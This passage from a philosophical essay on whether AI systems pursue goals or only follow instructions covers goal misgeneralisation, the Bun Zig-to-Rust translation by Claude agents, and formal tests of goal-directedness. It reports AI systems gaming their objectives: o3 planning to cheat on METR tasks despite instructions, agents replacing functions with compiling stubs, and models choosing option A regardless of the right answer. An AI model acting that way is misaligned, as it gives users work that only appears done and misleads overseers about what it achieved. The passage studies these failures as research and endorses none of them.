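A system can also go wrong when the specification is right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns a goal that matched the intended one in training and competently pursues that goal in new situations where the two differ. This can happen because training rewards behaviour, and several goals may lead to the same behaviour in every training situation.

The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used the game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun*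 (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It therefore seems to have run into most of those coins on its way to the end.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows even more clearly that the reward did not fully specify the goal. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, since the target had always been both yellow and a line. The preference must have come from the way this kind of network learns. A reward can fit many goals, just as an instruction can permit many behaviours, and the learning process determines which goal the agent acquires.

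*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot round the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although the penalties were visible to it. The agent's continued competence distinguishes this second failure from an ordinary breakdown like the first. Shah and colleagues stress that there was "no reward misspecification", because the agent had earned reward only for the right order. They add that describing the agent as having a goal doesn't imply that it has a desire or that the network represents the goal.

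Language models can show something similar. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. A model could therefore answer correctly and earn the reward for correctness either by solving the problem or by choosing A, and many learned to choose A. On new problems with the correct answers in random positions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, roughly what guessing would give. When the researchers shuffled the options in training, the same model scored about 67 per cent. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward mostly kept solving the problems.

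Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but always choosing A looks more like a fixed habit than a goal, because the model doesn't have to adapt what it does to anything. The agent that finds its way through unfamiliar levels to the right-hand end is a better example of a system with a goal that nobody gave it, even though it is much simpler.

### The reply that people wrote bad instructions

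An objector can say that in all these cases people gave bad instructions and got what they asked for. If a firm pays its salesmen by the number of calls they make, it should expect a lot of short calls.

This is mostly right for specification gaming. The boat maximised the score, which was the goal OpenAI had given it. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the specification, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. In their example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over. A better specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to be lined up with the blue one.

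But this reply only defends the premise that humans instructed the behaviour; it doesn't show that the system pursues nothing. The boat timed its circles to match the return of the targets, and it looks as goal-directed as a boat that wins races. The bad instruction explains why it had that goal and not a better one.

The reply is also weaker for o3 than for the boat. On one task, METR added explicit instructions, such as not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs, so it is hard to blame the wording. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so the cheating was probably a habit that had been rewarded in training. The objector can still say that the training rewards were badly designed, but then the bad instruction is one that the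 user neither wrote nor saw, and the model followed it over the one she did write.

The reply fails for goal misgeneralisation if "instruction" means the objective. In CoinRun, the system was rewarded for getting the coin, which is exactly what the researchers wanted, so rewriting the reward would not have helped. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about this case and adds that the two failures can occur together, when people specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats them as separate ways a model can acquire goals that its developers didn't intend.

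The objector can still reasonably reply that the CoinRun levels were a badly written part of the instruction, since Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. The experiments partly support this. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more general remedy, training on the situations where the system falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds this made goal misgeneralisation less likely, though it didn't always find the ideal behaviour.

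But this move requires people to rule out goals they haven't thought of. It is easy to see afterwards that the coin should have moved around. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a harder case, in which an AI system learns from labels that are always right to judge whether program code is correct. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what the human engineer would say about it, and either would score perfectly in training. To distinguish the two, the engineer would have to include examples she would get wrong, labelled with the right answers.

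## How scale hides the link between instruction and action

According to step 2 of the objection, an AI system looks autonomous only because it does more work, and does it faster, than people can follow. People do sometimes mistake speed and volume of work for autonomy in machines. But "scale" can mean several things, and each hides the link between an instruction and an action in a different way.

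### Speed, copies, long chains and unread parts

Speed hides the steps between a request and its result. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to summarise 500 contracts and look for savings, and a minute later she gets a summary that recommends dismissing the cleaning firm. She never mentioned the cleaners, so the recommendation may look like the agent's own idea. If she read the log, she would find that it followed from her request to look for savings. Logs are a good remedy if somebody reads them in time, but Wiener warned that people might understand a fast machine only after it had finished its task.

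When many copies of a system each follow instructions, their actions can add up to something nobody requested. When the power comes back after a winter blackout, thousands of thermostats switch on the heating at once and may overload the network again. Each thermostat is only responding to a cold room, though the combined effect could look like sabotage. Running many copies also makes rare behaviour common. If an agent misreads a certain request once in 1,000 runs, someone who runs it once a day will see the mistake about every three years, while a company that runs it 10,000 times a day will see it ten times a day.

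A long chain of steps can make the last one look unrelated to the request. For example, a scientist asks an agent for a chart. The charting program needs a newer version of another program, which needs a newer operating system, so the agent starts an upgrade and the computer restarts at three in the morning. A colleague who sees the restart might well think the agent upgraded the computer for reasons of its own.

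Finally, a system can have so many parts that nobody has read them all. If a tax office's software rejects every return from one village, the staff may joke that the computer dislikes the place. Perhaps a programmer who retired years ago wrote a rule about an old postcode, and none of the current staff have seen it.

Step 2 gives the right explanation in all these examples. But as a chain gets longer, the work becomes more likely to stop serving the request, and it becomes harder to check whether it has. Suppose each step has a 99 per cent chance of being one the person would accept, regardless of the other steps. The chance that she would accept every step in a chain of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

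### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The Zig version kept having memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) rejects.

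The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026. In a typical one, a copy of Anthropic's model Claude wrote some code, two more copies looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once, and the fastest output was around 1,300 lines a minute. This is an extreme case, since the typical stretches that Anthropic measured lasted under a minute.

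Nobody could have followed all of this. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 1,785 hours, or 45 forty-hour weeks, just to read the old code once. Reading one minute of output at the peak rate would take more than four hours.

Sumner asked for the same program in a different language, and that is more or less what he got. Someone who saw only the record of changes, with 695 entries in the busiest hour, might imagine a large team making its own decisions. But when the agents did something Sumner didn't want, he had their instructions changed and they stopped. For example, about two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to disrupt each other's work. One set aside the unfinished changes in their shared folder, another brought them back, and then another command wiped them. These are ordinary commands for a programmer working alone. Sumner had Claude add a rule against them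 to the workflow, and the work resumed.

This is perhaps the best example for an objector, because so much of what looks like initiative is one man's project carried out very fast. Sumner has an interest in presenting the project favorably, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But the result is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

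### How Sumner knew that he got what he asked for

Sumner mostly compared the new program with the old one. He didn't trace the new lines of code back to his instructions. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version. They made 1,386,826 checks of Bun's behaviour on Linux, and more than a million each on Mac and Windows. He accepted the translation once every test passed on every platform, after making sure that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

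The agents that reviewed the code saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, with the two versions side by side, and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The AI reviewers clearly helped, but they can't settle whether the agents followed instructions, because the same question applies to the reviewers.

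The comparison with the old program was necessary because the agents could satisfy an instruction without doing what Sumner wanted. When he asked them to get all the parts of the program to compile, they replaced faulty functions with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. His instruction had left room for this, though he hadn't noticed. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and within a few hours the stubs stopped appearing.

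The tests didn't catch everything either. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder number the agents left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Nobody had asked for a lower limit, and the million-odd checks hadn't ruled it out. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one doesn't have, but he doesn't regard those as translation errors. So neither "pass the tests" nor "behave like the old program" exactly described what he wanted, although both were close enough to be very useful.

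Most tasks come with no such standard. A company that tells an agent to cut its computing bill by 20 per cent can check next month's bill to see whether the agent hit the target. But the bill won't show whether the agent did it in a way the company would have accepted, and there is no older, trusted version of the work to compare it with. The Bun translation shows that an AI system can do an enormous amount of work and still do what somebody asked. Scale doesn't make obedience any more likely, though, and we know the system obeyed in this case because Sumner could check the result.

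### A machine whose every act somebody wrote down

Sumner's instructions were mostly general. When the code was wrong, he preferred to change the process that produced it rather than correct it by hand. This is a problem for a literal reading of step 1, in which people separately instructed everything the system did.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that would fit the literal reading perfectly. It holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. Beforehand, its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

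The machine could talk sensibly about anything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say that their colleague Jones thought of it. The example supports an objector's case about as well as any machine could, because every reply has an author and only the length of the list would stop us from finding out who it was.

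But nobody could write the list. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, the number of strings of 1,000 characters is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

Most strings of a thousand characters, about half a page, are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, about 10⁴⁷⁷ would remain. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considers a similar estimate for an hour-long conversation. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

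Storing the conversations as a tree, which Block also describes, wouldn't save enough space. Conversations with the same beginning would share a branch, and the programmers would write only one reply to each remark. But if the person types 500 of the 1,000 characters, she can do so in 30⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than 10⁷³⁸, and the machine needs an answer ready for each of them, including the gibberish.

This doesn't damage Block's own argument, because the machine only has to be logically possible to show that sensible behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. Someone who says that people instructed every act of an actual AI system needs more than logical possibility. A language model can respond to almost any half page of text, so nobody can have written out its responses in advance. No Rust version of Bun existed for anyone to store in the model line by line, either. People must have supplied something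 more general, either rules that cover many cases or training.

### Whether a general rule is still an instruction

The objector can give up the literal reading without losing much, because a general rule is still an instruction. A calculator follows its designers' instructions even when it adds two numbers that no one has added before. Parents who tell a child not to open the door to strangers are likewise giving an instruction that covers people they have never met.

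This reply refutes the view that a machine acts on its own whenever it meets a case its makers didn't consider. It works best when the rule settles the case, as the rules of addition do. Part of the Bun translation was like this. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn patterns in Zig into patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the other copies. The guide settles a line of code that follows it about as fully as the rules of addition settle a sum.

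The reply works less well for whatever the guide left open, and for the ability to follow the guide at all. The model got that ability from training, in which people supplied texts, tasks and rewards, but these didn't amount to a rule covering every new case. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun, for example, followed a general rule that its developers hadn't given it. Saying that they had instructed it to follow whichever rule training produced would again use "instructed" to mean only "caused".

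Block makes a related point in answering the objection that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The machine's intelligence will then be its own, just as ours would be our own even if our parents had produced it with enormous skill. He doesn't show that any particular machine is intelligent, and being intelligent is different from having goals. But his reply does show that "people did this" doesn't follow from "people made it able to do this".

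### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

Even when people wrote every rule, there may be nobody left who knows the rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought this had already happened by the early 1970s. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts two kinds of program. Some rest on an explicit theory. A user who thinks a mathematics program has given a wrong answer is disagreeing with mathematics he can look up, unless the program contains an error. Others are huge patchworks that teams of programmers put together over many years, such as the American military's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. By the time such a system comes into use, most of its original programmers have left, and no person or small team understands how it works.

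Weizenbaum argued that, as a result, people make decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knows, and that they can't change those rules because any substantial change to a system they don't understand will probably break it.

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that large AI programs are incomprehensible, according to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*. The lecturer's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. A person may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Weizenbaum didn't conclude that such programs have a will. In the book, he calls the programmer the sole lawgiver of the universes he creates, and says that programs "compliantly obey their laws". *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, an extract from the book, even compares them to actors more dutiful than any emperor or stage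 director ever commanded.

Weizenbaum therefore agrees with the objector that a program can follow its instructions even when no one understands it. But he also says that the Pentagon's systems have, in a very real sense, no authors. This poses a difficulty for the objector, because Samuel traced a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer, and these patchwork systems, like the large programs Minsky described, have no single programmer.

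Weizenbaum writes that the computer scientist, like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences, even when the authority to decide seems to lie with distant and anonymous forces. Earlier in the same article, he writes that "responsibility has altogether evaporated" and that no human is any longer responsible for what the machine says. These remarks are easy to quote out of context, but they are a complaint about policymakers who handed their decisions to technology they didn't understand while believing that they still made them. He doesn't explain how to divide the responsibility among a large team of programmers, most of whom have left. His view makes most sense if people are responsible for building or relying on a system that nobody understands, and not only for the outputs they foresaw.

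*Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, makes the idea of an incomprehensible system more precise by tying it to what people need to do with the system. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but not to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg also worried that people who depend on such systems must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Sumner avoided both, since his tests let him reject bad code without rewriting Bun by hand. This was possible because he could say in advance, in great detail, what a good result would do.

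### What scale cannot show

Scale explains why people lose track of how an instruction led to an action, but it can't show that the instruction accounts for the whole action. An accountant who can't trace a payment through a ledger of ten million entries hasn't shown that the books balance, because she would have the same difficulty if someone had stolen the money. Similarly, people would find it as hard to trace the behaviour of Block's machine, in which a person wrote every reply, as that of a system that had picked up a goal of its own in training.

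Step 2 also includes the false claim that systems look autonomous *only* because of scale. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and "everybody" and giving stock replies. It was about 200 lines long, according to Block, and ran no faster than a person could type. Anyone could have read the whole program in an afternoon, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. An objector may welcome this example because the appearance of a mind was certainly an illusion, but scale did not cause that illusion.

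CoinRun is a harder case for the objector. A single agent played a simple game, and researchers could watch every move it made. Its developers never instructed it to ignore the coin, so although nobody had read all the numbers in its network, reading them wouldn't have uncovered a forgotten instruction to do so.

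## Tests that tell a fixed procedure from the pursuit of a goal

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent learned what it was pursuing by moving the coin and watching where the agent ran. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a general test of whether a system pursues a goal or carries out a fixed procedure. Much of this work builds on an idea of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

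### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will move its queen out of danger without knowing anything about its circuits or code, because she assumes that it is trying to win. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. He contrasted this with the *physical stance*, where we predict a thing's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, where we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock.

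Dennett thought the intentional stance picks up real patterns that someone who knew only the physics would miss. In one of his examples, a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics would have to trace an enormous number of particles to predict the same thing. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says the human's success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. The prediction is also robust, because the husband will probably find another way if a road is closed or a shop has run out of wine.

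According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs. Korinek and Balwit adopt a similar standard for agents, and add that the same robot may be worth describing as an agent while it works and as a piece of metal when somebody recycles it.

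An objector could reply that talking about a machine's goals may be "useful" precisely because people have lost track of how the machine works, which is the claim in step 2 about AI agents. The Martian is a good answer to this, because it knows the whole mechanism and still misses the pattern. But that answer works only if describing the goal adds something to a full account of the mechanism, and in very simple machines it seems to add nothing.

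### The thermostat problem

The usual example is a thermostat. Dennett allows us to say that it closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. We could just as well say that it closes the switch whenever the room is below 65 degrees, which predicts the same behaviour without mentioning wants or thoughts.

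In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. It isn't credible, he argues, that a physiological account would find anything these behaviours share that the animal's other behaviours lack. They are united by their tendency to get food. He calls this the unity condition. A thermostat fails it because one mechanism already covers everything the thermostat does.

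Bennett's condition seems right, but it leaves open how much unity is enough and how to measure it. Three later proposals are attempts to define the difference exactly.

### Comparing a device with a goal-seeker

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behavior. A *device* is a rule that gives the system's next action, or its probable next action, based on what it has observed and done so far. An *agent* is a system that we describe by the goal it pursues, on the assumption that it usually picks one of the best actions for that goal.

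The test needs a record of the system's inputs and actions, a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals. It also needs a *prior*, a probability for each explanation before anyone looks at the behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the output:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

The bottom line adds up the probability of the behaviour under every explanation on the lists, each weighted by its prior.

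Suppose a robot's charger stands behind an obstacle that randomly blocks the left or right way round. The robot takes the open side in 10 layouts out of 10. A device that flips a coin would do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. A goal-seeker that picks the open side 95 per cent of the time would do it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. The result is therefore about 613 times as probable if the robot is seeking its charger as it is if the robot is choosing by coin flip.

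Someone who starts with a 1 per cent probability that the robot is a goal-seeker has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 613 gives about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of 86 per cent. Orseau and colleagues start from 50 per cent, which would give a probability of 99.8 per cent.

A goal-seeker is harder to tell from a device that follows the rule "turn away from the obstacle" than from a coin-flipper. If the device also works 95 per cent of the time, it takes the open side in all ten layouts with probability 0.599, exactly like the goal-seeker. The ten runs therefore leave the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. Suppose the prior is 10 per cent for the device, 1 per cent for the goal-seeker and the rest for the coin-flipper. After the ten runs, the probability that the robot seeks its charger is 9 per cent. If the device's prior is only 0.1 per cent, with the goal-seeker's still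 at 1 per cent, that probability is 79 per cent.

The answer now depends on the prior. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving simpler explanations more weight. An explanation that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. "Turn away from the obstacle" is simple because it doesn't involve a charger or a way of reaching one. If it is three bits shorter than the goal-based explanation, it starts out eight times as probable and remains so after the ten runs.

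More varied evidence can overturn this. Suppose the experimenters build five new layouts in which turning away from the obstacle leads away from the charger, and the robot heads for the charger every time. The goal-seeker would do this with probability 0.95⁵, and the device, which breaks its rule only 5 per cent of the time, with probability 0.05⁵. The ratio is 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to one. An exception added to the device's rule could account for the results, but it would make the rule longer and so less probable to begin with. This reasoning gives a numerical form to Bennett's unity condition, since the rule needs more exceptions as the layouts multiply, while the goal stays the same.

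Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the square in front of the triangle and its last move, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules. The only goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation won by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal won by about 940 to one. A goal also won when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, so the test doesn't require perfect behaviour. The device explanation won easily for a triangle that followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" covers everything it did, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls.

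On this approach, a system can count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

The list of devices gives the test a serious weakness, however. A computer program that works out the best way to reach a charger is itself a rule from inputs to actions, so it is also a device. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the list contains every possible program, describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, the length of a general program for turning goals into actions. The evidence for the goal therefore can't exceed a certain ratio, however long anyone watches. They consider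 also penalising programs for their running time, but this may count against devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they would make goals less probable too.

They therefore call their result a subjective probability, one that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. An agent can be described both as a device and by a goal, so calling the result subjective doesn't concede that the agent is only a device. Everyone agrees that an AI system is a program, and the test measures whether a goal also describes that program economically.

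### Changing what the actions do

The other weakness of this approach is that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe without trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test based on actual behaviour could wrongly count such a rock as an agent. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would stay as it was if somebody widened the pipe, whereas a company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

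The test starts with a list of variables. Experimenters change how one variable depends on the others, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the system's policy changes. From the results of many such experiments, an algorithm draws a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as the things those decisions are meant to achieve. The diagram also shows which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

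In the main example of Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The ice is slippery, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, with probability 0.30, so it should step right. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and has learned about the change will step left.

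The experimenters could leave the cheese where it was and change the ice instead, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The mouse should now step left to end up on the right, where the cheese is. A mouse with a fixed habit of stepping right would fail this test, and so would one that always steps towards the smell of cheese.

A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. If the experimenters make the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse stands, a mouse that wants cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. If it stops adjusting, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

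Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent on its own, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. If somebody replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, an existing thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat.

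Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems the same way. Most reinforcement learning systems stop learning after training, so if their actions began to have different effects, they would go on as before until somebody retrained them. Such a system is generally not an agent under the definition, but the training process is. The researchers conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

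Samuel would probably have liked this conclusion, since he thought that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's. It supports him in the case of the thermostat, where the designers would have adapted. It supports him less in the case of CoinRun, where an automatic procedure adapts rather than a person's intention. If the coin had been somewhere else in training, the training process would have produced a different agent without anyone rewriting the reward or the learning program.

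Language models are harder to classify because their parameters normally stay fixed during use, but they can read about a change and respond to it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same definition. It requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper excludes thermostats but credits language models with limited adaptation, because they adjust their responses to the conversation so far.

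The company could test this by telling the cost-cutting agent that the payroll servers are on a flat-rate contract, so switching them off would save nothing. If the agent then dropped them from its plan and looked for savings elsewhere, a goal of lowering the bill would explain its choice much better than a habit of switching off idle machines. If it still planned to switch them off, the habit would be the better explanation.

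The test can also reveal aims that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed training a recommendation system to increase the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how the user model was built. If developers built it from records of past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. The system's influence on people's opinions would then be goal-directed, even though its developers had chosen the objective to prevent this.

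The test fails when the experimenters leave out an important variable. If they forget to include the cheese, the algorithm may wrongly identify being on the right as the mouse's goal. The test can also miss a real agent that has no way of finding out about the change. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot working for exactly the same payoff, it merged them into a single agent, which they regard as an error. The case shows how hard it is to tell a perfectly cooperative machine from an extension of the person it works for by looking only at the purpose of their actions.

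### Scoring predictions against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that gives a score instead of a yes or no, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It expresses how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. This makes *goal-directedness* a matter of degree.

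The computation takes the system's policy, or a record of its behaviour, and a *utility function*, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the supposed goal. It also requires a way to try different policies in the same environment. For every possible level of success, it finds the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that would achieve that level, then uses whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system. It therefore doesn't assume that the system is good at reaching the goal.

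Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions and picks the one that serves the goal 90 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, while a random guess gives each 0.5. The score is the average advantage of the first prediction over the second:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

A system that picks the goal-serving action half the time scores 0, and one that always picks it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the mouse's score as 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69.

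Oddly, a system that picks the goal-serving action only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits. The score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is an accident, and a mouse that avoids cheese so reliably isn't doing it by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give such systems a negative score.

A measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal was tested in a small simulated world, where the system has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it a square too far. As the system's moves were made more random, its score fell almost to zero. When the goal was enlarged from one square to four, the score of the best possible policy for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. Likewise, if an instruction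 is so loose that nearly anything the system might do would satisfy it, satisfying it is poor evidence that the system was trying to.

This score also depends on which variables the experimenters choose to measure. If they leave out the goal the system is pursuing, it may score low and still be strongly goal-directed. The score also covers only the situations tested. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would have predicted the agent's behaviour about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. They add that computing the score may not be feasible for large, complicated systems.

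MEG also rates a thermostat as somewhat goal-directed. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would score the full 1 bit for keeping the temperature steady, though a system that makes thousands of varied choices could score much higher. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, and Kenton and colleagues exclude it unless they include its designers in the analysis.

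### Whether every behaviour fits some goal

A more basic objection to all such tests is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Whatever a system did, we can invent a function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a rock, which we can describe as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. If everything has a goal in this sense, saying that an AI system has one does not distinguish it from anything else.

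One reply is to penalise complexity. In the charger example, a critic could invent the goal of going left in the first layout, right in the second, and so on through the ten that the robot faced. This goal gives the observed turns a probability of 1. But there are 1,024 such lists of ten turns, and nobody had any reason to favour this one in advance, so its share of the prior is 1/1024. Multiplying the two gives 1/1024, the same as for the coin-flipping device, so the invented goal explains the turns no better than chance does. It also makes no prediction for an eleventh layout, whereas the goal of reaching the charger does.

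MacDermott and colleagues mention penalties for complexity, but they prefer to restrict which goals count. The experimenter can define goals over results in the world, such as where the robot ends up, but not over the robot's own actions. A system with fixed behaviour is perfectly directed at behaving as it does, so a score for that goal is worthless. For the same reason, they say, it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

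Kenton and colleagues can reply that an invented goal stops predicting behavior when the world changes. If somebody says the rock wants to roll down the hill, we can raise the ground in front of it and see whether it takes another way down.

These replies answer the trivial version of the objection, but not a more careful one. Each reply requires researchers to choose a language for measuring simplicity, which results count or which changes to try. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes that whether something is an agent depends on such choices, which together form a frame of reference. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and says there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either a system's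 behaviour or its internal states.

They are probably right that every test depends on such choices, but this doesn't make the results arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet once people agree to measure it from the platform, they can get it wrong. Similarly, once researchers decide which results and changes they care about, it is a matter of fact whether the robot goes round the new obstacle.

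The careful version doesn't help the objector much. If there were no fact about whether a system pursues goals, the claim that it only carries out its instructions would be just as much a matter of interpretation as the claim that it pursues goals.

### Why an instructed goal is still a goal

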